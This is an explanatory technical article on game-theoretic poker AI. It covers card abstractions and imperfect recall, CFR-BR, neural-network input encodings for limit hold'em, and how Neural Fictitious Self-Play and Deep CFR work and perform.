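Discarding information can leave a game without an equilibrium. Waugh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player picks left or right and tells the other. The second player can quit and lose 1 unit, or continue. Continuing erases the second player's memory of the choice, and they must then name it, winning 2 units if they are right and losing 10 if they are wrong. They could quit after "left" and answer "right" whenever they continue. This gains half a unit on average if the first player picks at random, but it loses 1 unit every time if the first player always picks left. No other plan guarantees a better result than losing 1 unit. The first player, however, cannot hold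 the second player's average gain below half a unit. These two figures would be equal in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. Here they differ, so the game has no equilibrium if players randomise separately at each decision.

The proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium also does not hold in general for such games. Researchers still used CFR on poker abstractions without this guarantee. Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018), in *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games*, later worked on restoring a limit on how much a player can lose.

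Early tests in limit hold'em gave little reason to accept this drawback. In experiments by Waugh and colleagues, a program that remembered its buckets from earlier rounds, with eight per round, played level with a program of the same size that forgot them and used 64, 512 and 4,096 new buckets on the flop, turn and river. Using the spare memory for new information produced a larger gain. Hand strength does not distinguish a hand that is strong because of its private cards from one that is strong because of public cards that help both players, so the group sorted flops into 20 types and added the type to the program's input. A program with public-card types on both the flop and the turn beat a remembering program of about the same size by 7 mbb/g, and it won one of the limit events at the 2008 competition.

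The 2013 study found a clearer advantage for discarding earlier buckets. It compared six ways of grouping hands, each with and without discarding, at the sizes in the table. Every pair of the resulting programs played 10 million hands, and all six that discarded earlier buckets beat all six that kept them. The best program used earth mover's distance for the first three rounds and the eight-number description on the river, and it won 21.2 mbb/g on average against the others. The program that grouped hands the same way but kept earlier buckets lost 5.3 mbb/g on average.

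### When a finer abstraction plays worse

A finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy, contrary to what designers had assumed. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, using Leduc hold'em, which is small enough to measure exploitability exactly. When neither player could tell a private jack from a private queen, the first player's strategy was exploitable for 272.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, the figure rose to 359.9. An abstraction can have several equilibria, so the group also compared the least exploitable one in each, and the finer abstraction still did worse, at 357.7 against 272.2.

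A small game, simplified from one in their paper, shows how this happens. Ann chooses a row and Ben chooses a column at the same time, and the table shows how much Ann wins.

| | Ben plays C | Ben plays D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann plays A | 8 | 0 |
| Ann plays B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose an abstraction lets Ann play only B and Ben play only C. Ann plays B, which wins at least 5 in the real game. A finer abstraction lets Ann play A as well. Against C, A wins 8 and B wins 5, so Ann always plays A. In the real game Ben can respond with D, and she wins nothing. The extra choice hurt her because the abstraction left out Ben's reply to it. Her best strategy in the full game is to play B eight times in nine and A otherwise, which guarantees 5⅓.

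Waugh and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the opponent keeps every option of the full game. Ann would then be choosing the strategy with the best worst-case result, and having more strategies to choose from cannot make that result worse. But solving limit hold'em with an unrestricted opponent would take far too much memory, so both sides had to use buckets. Kroer and Sandholm write in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* that each later guarantee covered only particular kinds of abstraction, and that the subject "remains poorly understood".

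Waugh's group expected the same problem to be common in Texas hold'em. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues tested this, having found a way to calculate exploitability in the full game. They compared four grouping methods. One used percentile buckets and kept earlier buckets in memory. The other three discarded earlier buckets and used percentiles with public-card types, k-means, or k-means with public-card types. For all four, exploitability fell steadily as the abstraction grew, with diminishing gains. This is good evidence about the methods competitors used, but other groupings could still have the problem, since nothing in the theory prevents it.

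### Overfitting to the abstraction

The same study found that running CFR longer could also make a strategy worse. Exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even though the strategy kept getting closer to perfect within the abstraction. This resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

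Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) report results for two abstractions of 57 million information sets in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*. With ten buckets per round and memory of earlier buckets, exploitability fell to 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then rose to 305. With 9,000 buckets per round and no memory of earlier buckets, it fell to 241 within an hour, then rose to 289. Stopping early would have reduced the final exploitability only slightly.

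Another result from 2011 suggests that the equilibrium of an abstraction is the wrong target. The Alberta group trained some strategies on altered payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for the winner of each hand, to make them more aggressive. In one abstraction, the unaltered equilibrium was exploitable for 235.3 mbb/g and the strategy trained with the bonus for 227.5. The changed payoffs may have offset some errors from the grouping by chance.

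### CFR-BR: training against an unrestricted opponent

The solution was to group only one player's cards. An unrestricted opponent running CFR would need about 140 terabytes of memory, so the 2012 paper replaced it with an opponent that plays a best response ("BR") to the grouped player's current strategy. A best response already chooses the best action everywhere, so it has no regret to reduce and the program does not have to store running totals for it.

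Calculating a complete best response took 76 days of processor time, far too long to repeat in every iteration. CFR-BR therefore calculates only a part of it each time:

1. Deal a random flop and turn.
2. For those public cards, work out the opponent's best play on the turn and river with every possible private hand.
3. Update the grouped player's regrets against that play.
4. Update the opponent's preflop and flop strategy by ordinary CFR, and discard the best response.

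The opponent then takes up only about one gigabyte. If the player whose hands are grouped remembers its earlier buckets, its average strategy provably approaches the least exploitable one that the buckets can express. The proof does not cover abstractions that discard earlier buckets, but CFR-BR improved those just as much in practice.

Johanson and colleagues checked the method on a two-round version of hold'em small enough to solve against an unrestricted opponent directly. Grouping both players' cards gave a strategy exploitable for 144 mbb/g. Solving against the unrestricted opponent gave 81, and CFR-BR reached the same figure. In the full game, the improvement was larger:

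| Abstraction of limit hold'em | Information sets | CFR (mbb/g) | CFR-BR (mbb/g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 buckets per round, remembered | 57 million | 305.0 | 92.6 |
| 9,000 buckets per round, discarded | 57 million | 289.3 | 60.7 |
| Hyperborean's 2011 competition abstraction | 5.8 billion | 104.4 | 37.2 |

The 2012 paper reported an exploitability of 41.2 mbb/g for the largest abstraction. According to Johanson's 2016 thesis, the group left the program running after submitting the paper, and exploitability fell to 37.2 mbb/g. Even with only two buckets per round, CFR-BR produced a strategy exploitable for 218.5 mbb/g, less than most of the 2010 competition programs that the group had measured. That strategy would fit on a floppy disk.

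The safer CFR-BR strategies did worse in ordinary matches, losing by roughly 17 to 26 mbb/g to CFR strategies that used the same buckets. A CFR strategy is close to an equilibrium within its abstraction, so no other strategy with those buckets can beat it by much. CFR-BR wins less in these matches because it also guards against plays that an opponent limited to those buckets could never make.

CFR-BR also allowed a fairer comparison of abstractions, because it finds roughly the least exploitable strategy each one can represent. In the 2013 study, discarding buckets from earlier rounds had no consistent advantage in exploitability under CFR. Under CFR-BR, the best abstraction that discarded them reached 64.8 mbb/g, compared with 84.0 for its counterpart that remembered them. Most of the benefit came from moving buckets to earlier rounds. When the discarding abstraction kept the allocation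 of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 buckets across the four rounds, its exploitability was 89.8, slightly worse than with remembering.

Percentile grouping in every round had seemed to be an exception to the advantage of discarding information from earlier rounds. After publication, Marcin Dukaczewski pointed out to Johanson that hand strength has only 1,950 possible values on the river, so 7,050 of the discarding program's 9,000 river buckets were empty. Moving the unused capacity to the flop and turn lowered its exploitability from 94.8 to 85.7 mbb/g, below the 89.6 of the version that kept this information.

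In 2012 the Alberta group tried to solve the whole game this way. They merged only suits in the first three rounds and used just over two million buckets on the river. The program needed about two terabytes of memory and ran on 1,024 processor cores. It reached 26.6 mbb/g, and Johanson concluded that grouping at that scale would not reach the target of 1. Cepheus went back to merging only suits, which loses no information.

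## Raw cards and the betting record as inputs to a network

When designers build an abstraction, they decide in advance which hands to treat as the same. The alternative is to give a neural network the raw cards and bets and let it learn which situations call for similar play. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns one list of numbers into another, such as a probability for each action, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Most networks accept only lists of one fixed length, but a player who has to act may have seen two cards or seven, and anywhere from no actions to 22. The designer therefore has to choose a way to write every situation in the same number of slots.

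That choice limits what the network can learn. If two situations produce the same list, the network plays them identically, however long it trains.

### Four card vectors and a betting tensor

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, represented each information set of limit hold'em as 288 zeros and ones. They left out hand strengths and other calculated features because they wanted to rely on as little poker knowledge as possible.

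The cards take up 208 of the network's input numbers. Each of the four rounds has its own vector (a list of numbers) with 52 slots, one for every card in the deck. The first vector has a 1 for each of the player's two private cards, the second has a 1 for each of the three flop cards, and the third and fourth have a 1 for the turn and river cards. The vector for a round that has not started contains only zeros.

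The other 80 inputs encode the betting. The betting record starts as a tensor, which is a table with more than two dimensions. Each cell records whether a given player (2 options), in a given round (4), after a given number of raises (5, from none to four), took a given action (3). The actions are fold, call and raise, with a check counted as a call and a bet as a raise. That makes 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 120 cells. In a two-player game a fold ends the hand, so no decision follows one and the fold cells are unnecessary. Dropping them leaves 2 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 80.

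The same encoding gives 30 numbers for Leduc hold'em. Suits never matter in Leduc, so each of the two rounds needs only three card slots, one per rank, for a total of 6. The betting record takes the other 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24.

Fixed bet sizes make the tensor this small. In limit hold'em, the round and the number of raises determine how much each player has put in, so the record does not need to include bet amounts, although it would in no-limit hold'em.

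With raw input, situations that differ only in suit names have their 1s in different slots, so the network also has to learn from experience to play them the same way. An abstraction's designer would have grouped these situations in advance.

### One hand encoded in full

Suppose Ann deals and gets the ace of spades and the ace of hearts. She raises before the flop and Ben calls. The flop is the king of diamonds, the seven of clubs and the two of spades. Ben checks, Ann bets, and Ben raises, which is called a check-raise. Ann must now fold, call or raise.

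The order of the slots makes no difference as long as it never changes. This example numbers them from 0 and lists the cards suit by suit (spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs), with each suit running from the ace, two and three up to the king. The private cards occupy slots 0 to 51, the flop 52 to 103, the turn 104 to 155 and the river 156 to 207. The slot for an action is

208 + 40p + 10r + 2k + a

Here p is 0 for the dealer and 1 for the other player, and r is the round, from 0 for the preflop to 3 for the river. The variable k is the number of raises so far in the round, and a is 0 for a call or check and 1 for a raise or bet. The big blind counts as the first preflop bet, so k starts at 1 preflop and at 0 in the other rounds.

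| Event | Calculation | Slot that holds a 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann holds the ace of spades | 0 | 0 |
| Ann holds the ace of hearts | 13 | 13 |
| The two of spades is on the flop | 52 + 1 | 53 |
| The king of diamonds is on the flop | 52 + 38 | 90 |
| The seven of clubs is on the flop | 52 + 45 | 97 |
| Ann raises preflop, after one bet | 208 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 | 211 |
| Ben calls preflop, after two bets | 208 + 40 + 0 + 4 + 0 | 252 |
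| Ben checks the flop, after no bets | 208 + 40 + 10 + 0 + 0 | 258 |
| Ann bets the flop, after no bets | 208 + 0 + 10 + 0 + 1 | 219 |
| Ben raises the flop, after one bet | 208 + 40 + 10 + 2 + 1 | 261 |

The other 278 slots hold 0. The network reads the ten 1s all at once, with nothing to mark which action came first.

### Why this record loses nothing

The tensor does not store the order of the actions directly, but the order can always be worked out because, in a two-player betting round, a player acts at most once at each raise count. A raise increases the count, and a call ends the round unless it is the round's first action. After an opening call, the other player either raises, which increases the count, or calls, which ends the round, so no two actions share a cell.

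To rebuild a round, go through the raise counts from lowest to highest and apply these rules:

1. If only one player acted at a count, that action comes next.
2. If one player called and the other raised, the call came first, because a raise would have moved the count up.
3. If both players called, these were the first two actions of the round, and the rules of the game fix who went first.

On the flop in Ann's hand, both players acted when the count was 0. Ben's entry is a call and Ann's is a raise, so Ben checked and then Ann bet. Ben's raise is the only action at a count of 1, so it came last.

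None of the 288 numbers directly gives the seat of the player to act, but it can also be worked out from the betting record. Players take turns within a round, so the player who started the round acts next after an even number of actions, and the other player acts next after an odd number. The dealer acts first preflop and second in every later round. In the example there are three actions on the flop, so the player to act went second on the flop and must be the dealer. This works even if the tensor labels the players "me" and "opponent" instead of by seat. It may still be harder for a network to learn this than to read a label.

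The pot can be worked out too. Ann and Ben each put in 20 units before the flop, then Ann bet 10 and Ben raised to 20, so the pot is 70 and Ann needs 10 to call.

The card vectors also keep all the card information that matters to play. They separate private from public cards, show the round in which each public card appeared, and omit only the order of cards dealt together. Each of the 319 trillion information sets therefore has its own list of 288 numbers.

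Because the order of play can be rebuilt, the list also contains every earlier list that the same player saw in the hand. If we remove Ben's raise, Ann's bet, Ben's check, the flop, Ben's call and Ann's raise, in that order, we return to Ann's first decision. The input therefore has perfect recall, meaning it keeps everything the player has seen and done.

### The shorter input in research software

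Popular software packages use a much shorter list. *RLCard* (Zha, Lai and colleagues, 2019) is a toolkit for training programs on card games by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. It defines a state as everything that can be "observed from the view of one player in a specific timestep", which leaves open how much of the past the input should keep. Each game has a default encoding, which users can replace by rewriting a single function.

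PettingZoo, a library of games for several learning programs, builds its limit hold'em on RLCard. Its documentation describes a layout of 72 slots. The first 52 mark the cards the player can see, private and public together. The other 20 are split into five for each of the four rounds. The documentation labels these "Chips raised", but its index table numbers the five slots from 0 to 4, so they record how many raises the round has had. A separate list of four numbers, the action mask, shows which of the moves call, raise, fold and check are legal. If a player makes an illegal move, the game ends and that player loses one point.

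*BluffJAX*, the 2026 collection of games, uses the same 52 card slots and 20 raise slots for limit hold'em, and adds one slot per player for position relative to the small blind. With two players, the input has 74 numbers.

In PettingZoo's layout, the input for Ann's decision after the check-raise has nine 1s. Five mark the cards, in slots 0, 1, 13, 38 and 45. The other four record the number of raises in each betting round, in slots 53 (one before the flop), 59 (two on the flop), 62 (none yet on the turn) and 67 (none yet on the river).

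### What the shorter input merges

The five card slots do not show which two cards are Ann's. The same five slots would hold a 1 if she held the king of diamonds and the seven of clubs, and the flop were the ace of spades, the ace of hearts and the two of spades. In both cases she has a pair of aces with a king, a seven and a two, but in the second case the aces are on the board, where Ben can use them too.

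Counting Ben's possible hands gives a sense of the difference. After the flop there are 47 cards Ann has not seen, so Ben could have 1,081 different hands. When the aces are Ann's, 36 of those hands are ahead of her: 9 that make three of a kind and 27 that make two pair. One ties, and she is ahead of the other 1,044, or 97%. When the aces are on the board, 340 hands are ahead of her:

- 91 hands with at least one ace
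- 63 other pairs
- 126 hands with a two, which makes two pair
- 60 hands with a king and a card between an eight and a queen

Nine more tie, so she is ahead of 732, or 68%. A network with the 72-number input has to play both situations the same way.

The problem grows as more cards appear. On the flop, any two of the five visible cards could be the private ones, so each set of visible cards could come from 10 different deals. By the river, there are 21 ways to choose the two private cards from seven and 20 ways to divide the remaining five among the flop, turn and river, so each set could come from 420 deals.

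The raise counts also merge different betting sequences. Suppose Ben checks the flop, Ann bets, Ben raises and Ann calls. The flop slots record two raises, counting the bet as one. They would record the same if Ben had bet, Ann had raised and Ben had called, although Ann would then have raised last instead of Ben. For any number of raises above zero, exactly two sequences can finish a round, and they always differ in who raised last. The input therefore omits important evidence about who has the stronger hand.

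This loss reduces the 7 × 9 × 9 = 567 ways of reaching the river to 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. Seven betting sequences lead from the preflop to the flop, but they contain only four different numbers of raises, from zero to three. The flop and turn rounds each have nine sequences that lead to the next round, with five different numbers of raises.

PettingZoo's layout also omits the player's seat. When Ben opens the flop betting, the flop raise count is zero. If he checks, it is still zero when Ann has to act, so the betting slots are the same in both cases. The two seat inputs in *BluffJAX* solve this problem. Together, the seat and the raise count are enough to rebuild the whole betting sequence of the current round. For example, a non-dealer facing one bet on the flop must have checked first, while a dealer facing one bet must have seen an opening bet. The 74-number input still loses the order of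 the betting in earlier rounds.

| On the river | 288 numbers | 74 numbers | 72 numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betting histories before the river | 567 | 100 | 100 |
| Points at which a player may act | 5,670 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Card combinations | 56.2 billion | 134 million | 134 million |
| Different inputs | 3.2 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 6.7 × 10^10 |

For Leduc hold'em, *BluffJAX* uses 36 numbers, but they hold less information than Heinrich and Silver's 30, which keep everything. The 36 are three for the private card's rank, three for the public card's rank, and fifteen for each player's contribution to the pot. Five betting sequences can finish the first round, but they lead to only three possible contributions, so some sequences look the same. The numbers also leave out the player's seat, so opening the second round looks the same as answering a check in it. For Kuhn poker, the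 smallest of the games, the package uses nine numbers that include the seat, and these do separate all 12 information sets.

### What merging costs a learner

A small example shows how merging betting sequences costs money. Ann has a middling hand. The preflop betting put 40 units in the pot, and the flop betting, with two raises, added 40 more. Ben now bets 20 on the turn, which makes the pot 100, and Ann must pay 20 or fold. For simplicity, suppose there is no betting on the river.

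Suppose Ann wins 10% of the time if Ben check-raised the flop, and 30% of the time if he bet and then only called her raise. Calling after the check-raise is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 units, so she should fold. Calling after the bet and call is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = +16 units. If the two cases are equally common, a player with the full record averages 8 units by folding after the check-raise and calling otherwise. A player who cannot tell the cases apart does best by always calling, which averages 4 units.

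The percentages are invented, and the actual loss will vary by situation. Merging two cases loses nothing when the right play is the same in both. But the river has 567 betting histories and the short input keeps 100, so there are many chances for a mistake.

An abstraction saves memory by forgetting earlier buckets, but a neural network saves less by dropping information because its size does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Heinrich and Silver's network for limit hold'em has hidden layers (the steps between input and output) of 1,024, 512, 1,024 and 512 units. With 288 inputs and three outputs, it has about 1.87 million weights. Cutting the input to 72 numbers would remove about 221,000 of them, or 12%. A shorter input could still speed up learning by removing irrelevant differences, but the 72-number input removes relevant ones too.

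### Perfect recall and the convergence proofs

Losing perfect recall also undermines the theory behind self-play methods. Heinrich and Silver's method builds on fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds a best response to the opponent's average past strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore needs a correct way of averaging strategies, which depends on perfect recall.

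Averaging the probabilities at each information set separately gives the wrong answer, because some strategies reach a given information set more often than others. Suppose Ann wants to average two old strategies with equal weight. The first has a 90% chance of making the choices that lead to a certain spot on the turn, and it always bets there. The second has a 10% chance of making those choices, and it always checks there. If Ann tossed a coin before each hand to choose between them, she would bet 90% of the times she got to that spot, not the 50% that a simple average gives.

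The correct formula weights each strategy by the probability of the player's own earlier choices. Write x₁(s) for the product of the probabilities that strategy π₁ gave to all the actions the player took on the way to information set s, and x₂(s) for the same product under π₂. If the two strategies have weights λ₁ and λ₂, the average strategy σ plays each action a in proportion to

λ₁ x₁(s) π₁(s, a) + λ₂ x₂(s) π₂(s, a)

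With perfect recall, the player's own earlier choices are part of the information set, so x₁(s) and x₂(s) each have a single value. Heinrich and Silver assume perfect recall before they introduce the formula. If an input merges histories in which the player made different choices, there is no longer one correct weight.

The merged flop sequences provide an example. In strategy A, Ann raises if Ben bets the flop and checks if he checks. In strategy B, she calls if he bets, and if he checks, she bets and then calls his raise. When Ben checks the turn, Ann always bets under A and always checks under B. Suppose she tosses a coin before the hand to choose between the strategies. If the flop betting went bet, raise, call, she must be following A, so she bets the turn when Ben checks. If it went check, bet, raise, call, she must be following B, so she checks.

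Ann can copy this behaviour without the coin if she has the full record, because she can base her action on the flop betting. The two cases look the same in the short input, so she has to bet with the same probability in both. No strategy based on that input behaves like the average of A and B, so the network may be unable to represent the average that fictitious play is supposed to approach.

The proof for CFR also assumes perfect recall. Programs whose card abstractions discarded earlier buckets still played well, but they kept every check, bet, call and raise, so their success is little evidence of how discarding the betting would affect play.

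A complete record removes one obstacle that no amount of training could overcome, but it does not restore the guarantee by itself. The proofs cover exact averages and best responses, or approximations that become accurate enough, and a network is not guaranteed to produce either.

### Other ways to present a hand

OpenSpiel, a library of games from Google DeepMind, gives the two kinds of input separate names. Its information-state tensor is for methods that need perfect recall, and its observation tensor describes the current position and may leave out how the players got there. In its Leduc hold'em, for example, the information-state tensor includes the sequence of bets, and the observation tensor replaces this with the amount each player has put into the pot. Researchers can therefore choose between them deliberately, rather than discover later that a default input treats different betting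 sequences as the same.

Deep CFR, a version of CFR that uses networks in place of tables of regrets, learns its own description of the cards. It gives every card three lists of weights, called embeddings, for its rank, its suit and the particular card. It adds these together for each card, then totals the private cards, flop, turn and river separately. The rank embedding lets the network transfer what it learns about one ace to the others, which separate slots for 52 cards do not do directly. As Li and colleagues describe it, each position in the betting sequence has one number for whether a bet occurred and another for its size. The size matters in no-limit hold'em, where bets in the same position can differ greatly.

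Li and colleagues arranged the input to their own no-limit program as a stack of grids, like the colour layers of a digital image. This suits convolutional networks, which look for local patterns and were first widely used on images. Each card grid has four rows for the suits and thirteen columns for the ranks. The six card grids show the private cards, the flop, the turn, the river, all public cards, and all visible cards. The last two repeat information from the first four so that the network does not have to combine the cards itself.

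The 24 action grids record the betting in order, with room for six actions in each of the four rounds. Each grid has a column for each betting option (nine in the experiments) and four rows: the first player's action, the second player's action, the sum of the two, and the legal actions. The input has 312 numbers for the cards and 864 for the betting. Separate parts of the network process the cards and the betting before later layers combine the results.

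Transformers can read sequences of varying length, so in principle they need no fixed slots. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, used one to let a program learn about its opponent from earlier hands. The program represents the current hand with separate arrays for cards and actions, a design copied from the no-limit program AlphaHoldem. It represents previous hands as a sequence of tokens, each standing for one event of five types: the program's action, the opponent's action, a private card, a public card or an opponent's card.

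One transformer turns each past hand into a short list of numbers, and a second takes the lists for all past hands as input. Murgoci and colleagues left out the rewards because the actions and cards already determine who won and how much. They tested the program on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, not on the full game.

This input contains more than an information set, which describes only one hand. An equilibrium strategy doesn't require information about earlier hands, because each hand starts afresh. Earlier hands matter only to a player who wants to find and exploit an opponent's mistakes.

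Language models receive the hand as ordinary text. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, published the complete template they used for limit hold'em. It begins with the rules and the ranking of poker hands, and then lists these items:

- the current betting round and the player's position
- the player's private cards
- the public cards
- the player's chips in the pot, and all the chips in the pot
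- the number of raises in each of the four rounds
- the history of all players' actions
- the legal actions

The model has to reply with one of the legal actions in a fixed format. This text lists private and public cards separately, and the action history removes the ambiguity in the raise counts. The chips and raise counts add no information beyond the history, but they spare the model arithmetic that a language model might get wrong.

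A model may not learn to use everything in its prompt, even when the prompt is complete. Wang and colleagues trained their language models to imitate a teacher, a reinforcement learning program they had built with the RLCard toolkit. If the teacher used the toolkit's default input, its choices could not depend on who made the last raise in an earlier round. A language model could then receive the whole betting history and still learn to imitate a teacher that lacked part of it.

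### Tests of one input against another

Li and colleagues compared inputs directly, though for no-limit hold'em. They trained their program four times on the same number of samples, each time with a different input, and compared the four versions using Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by their results against one another.

| Input | Training time (hours) | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
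| Plain vectors, in the style of Deep CFR | 3.8 | 78 |
| Cards and actions together in one stack of grids | 5.4 | 359 |
| Separate card and action grids, without past actions | 6.3 | 896 |
| Separate card and action grids, with past actions | 8.4 | 1,597 |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence, because those two versions differ mainly in the betting history. Removing it lowered the rating by 701 points. The plain vectors included the betting history but did much worse than the grids without it, so having the information in the input was not enough. However, the network that read plain vectors also lacked the convolutional layers used for grids, so the first row may reflect a weaker network as much as a weaker input. All four ratings compare the programs only with one another and do not measure how far each one was from perfect play.

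The 701-point loss does not apply to limit hold'em, where the loss is probably smaller. Removing the past actions in no-limit hold'em also removes the bet sizes, whereas the 72-number input keeps the number of raises in every round and therefore the size of the pot.

Murgoci and colleagues tested the value of seeing earlier hands by hiding them from a program that had trained with them. Against weak opponents with fixed habits, the program won about twice as much per hand when it could see the earlier hands. The test did not measure the value of the betting record within a hand, which the program could see in both cases.

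Neither Heinrich and Silver nor the papers that introduced RLCard and *BluffJAX* trained the same method on two different inputs for limit hold'em, so their results cannot show how much strength a program loses with the shorter input. A researcher could easily test this by changing only the input and keeping the algorithm and the rest of the network the same.

The loss from merging betting histories can also be studied without a network. A player who sees only the 72 numbers is playing an abstraction of the game, with 67 billion possible inputs on the river. Merging inputs that differ only by a swap of suits would reduce these to about 3 billion. The Alberta group has already run CFR-BR, which trains a player restricted to an abstraction against an unrestricted opponent, on a competition abstraction with 5.8 billion information sets. CFR-BR is not guaranteed to find the best strategy for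 the 72 numbers, because a player who sees only those numbers lacks perfect recall. But the exploitability of the strategy it found would be an upper limit on that of the best one, and a low figure would mean that the merged histories matter less than the counts suggest.

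## What neural networks and language models have learned from these inputs

An input that keeps everything a player has seen makes good play possible, but the network still has to learn how to play well. Heinrich and Silver designed their 288-number input for Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), a method in which the program learns by playing against a copy of itself.

### How Neural Fictitious Self-Play works

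Fictitious play needs a new best response to the opponent's average strategy at every step, and calculating each one exactly would take far too long in limit hold'em. NFSP therefore trains one neural network to approximate the best response by predicting how much each action will win, and another to approximate the average strategy by giving a probability for each action. Each player stores examples from past hands in two memories.

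In limit hold'em, training repeats these steps:

1. Before each hand, each player chooses one network to follow until the hand ends: the best-response network with probability 10%, or the average network with probability 90%.
2. After every action, the player saves the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in its first memory, which holds the latest 600,000 of these records.
3. If the player is following its best-response network, it also saves the situation and the action in its second memory, which has room for 30 million records and reaches much further back.
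4. For every 256 actions, the program updates each network twice, using 256 randomly chosen records each time.

The best-response network learns from the first memory by Q-learning. Each update moves its estimate for an action towards the reward that followed plus the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. In poker the reward comes only when the hand ends, so the final win or loss takes many updates to reach the estimates for earlier decisions.

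The average network learns from the second memory by predicting which action the player took. This correctly averages the old strategies, weighting each by how often it reaches a situation. If Ann plays the two old strategies from the earlier turn example for the same number of hands, her memory of that situation contains nine bets for every check, so the network learns to bet 90% of the time.

The 10% in the first step is a compromise. A player who always followed the best-response network would be doing ordinary deep Q-learning, while one who always followed the average network would never produce examples of its best responses, so the average network would have nothing new to learn from.

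### Why ordinary deep Q-learning fails

Deep Q-learning trains a single network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), and takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random exploration. It learned to play many Atari video games at a human level, but in poker a player usually has to mix actions. In the river model, a DQN player in Ann's seat would bluff with all her losing hands or with none. If she never bluffs, Ben learns to fold to every bet. Ann then learns to bluff every time, Ben learns to call every time, and Ann learns to stop bluffing again.

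The average over such a cycle could still be close to an equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver tested this on Leduc hold'em by adding a network that tracked DQN's average behaviour without affecting it. They tried 12 combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory type. Even with the best combination, DQN's own strategy was highly exploitable and its average did not approach an equilibrium. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 in the game's payoff units, a level that exact fictitious play reaches after about 1,000 passes through the whole game.

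Heinrich and Silver attribute DQN's problems to its training data. DQN learns only from hands played with its latest strategy, so its examples cover few situations and change abruptly whenever the strategy does. By contrast, an NFSP player mostly faces an average strategy that changes slowly.

Their other Leduc tests support this explanation. When the second memory kept only recent examples, training diverged. When the players followed their best-response networks half the time, exploitability stopped falling too early.

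*BluffJAX* found the same pattern with two newer reinforcement learning methods, PPO and PQN. Both tended to oscillate on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. Adding NFSP's average network improved both methods in both games, though neither reached optimal play in Leduc.

### The first limit hold'em results

For the full game, Heinrich and Silver tried nine configurations of NFSP and played the best one against the top three limit programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It lost to all three:

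| Opponent | NFSP's result (mbb/g) |
| --- | --- |
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

Heinrich and Silver do not label the ± figures or give the length of these matches. The figures are probably standard errors, because the paper gives a standard error of under 10 mbb/g for similar matches against SmooCT during training. If so, a 95% interval is about twice as wide, and only the loss to escabeche is clearly different from zero. If the figures are 95% intervals, all three losses are clearly different from zero.

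The training matches lasted 25,000 hands each, which gives a standard error below 10 mbb per hand only if the standard deviation of a single hand's result is less than about 1,600 mbb. A player who calls a single preflop raise already has 2,000 mbb in the pot, so the group probably played more hands or used a method that reduces the effect of luck.

The version in the table always takes the action to which the average network gives the highest probability. This version lost about 20 mbb/g against SmooCT during training, while the average strategy lost about 50. Under the theory of fictitious play, however, it is the average strategy that should approach an equilibrium. A player who never randomises can still bluff reasonably often by always bluffing with certain weak hands, but an opponent could learn which ones.

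Heinrich and Silver measured NFSP's exploitability in Leduc but not in limit hold'em, so how exploitable it is in the larger game is unknown. They call NFSP competitive with superhuman programs because the top half of the field in the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition won up to 50 mbb/g from one another. The match results support that claim only for the three opponents NFSP played.

### How Deep CFR works

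NFSP inherits a weakness of fictitious play, which in practice approaches an equilibrium more slowly than CFR. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a neural version of CFR instead. Deep CFR trains a network to predict the regrets that CFR would store in a table, so it can estimate them for situations it did not see in training.

Each iteration works as follows for one player, say Ann, and then for the other:

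1. Deal random cards and go through the game. At Ann's decisions, try every legal action. At Ben's decisions, pick one action at random from his current strategy.
2. At each of Ann's decisions, calculate each action's advantage, which is how much more it won than her current mixture of actions. Save the advantages in a memory that holds 40 million situations.
3. At each of Ben's decisions, save the probabilities he used in a separate memory.
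4. After many such passes (10,000 in the main tests), train a new network from scratch to predict the saved advantages, giving more weight to later iterations.
5. Use regret matching on the network's predictions to set Ann's next strategy.

After all iterations, a final network learns the average strategy from the probabilities saved in step 3, and this network plays the matches.

The network predicts an average advantage, whereas CFR uses a total, but this does not change the strategy because regret matching depends only on the proportions between actions. In the river model, dividing Ann's totals by the number of iterations would not change how often she bluffs.

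Brown and colleagues changed how regret matching handles cases where no action has a positive predicted regret. Standard CFR would choose at random, but Deep CFR plays the action with the highest prediction. Network errors can turn a small positive regret into a negative one, and in their tests, choosing at random in such cases raised the final exploitability by about 50%. Updating the old network instead of training a new one from scratch also raised it by about 50%.

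As in NFSP, the memories have to represent all of training, so records are stored by reservoir sampling, which replaces them at random so that every record has the same chance of being kept, however old it is. When Brown and colleagues kept only the most recent records, exploitability began to rise as soon as the memory was full.

"Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization" proves an upper bound on Deep CFR's average regret. More iterations alone cannot bring this bound to zero, because one term depends on the network's prediction error. That term is also multiplied by the number of information sets, which makes the bound far too loose to be useful in limit hold'em.

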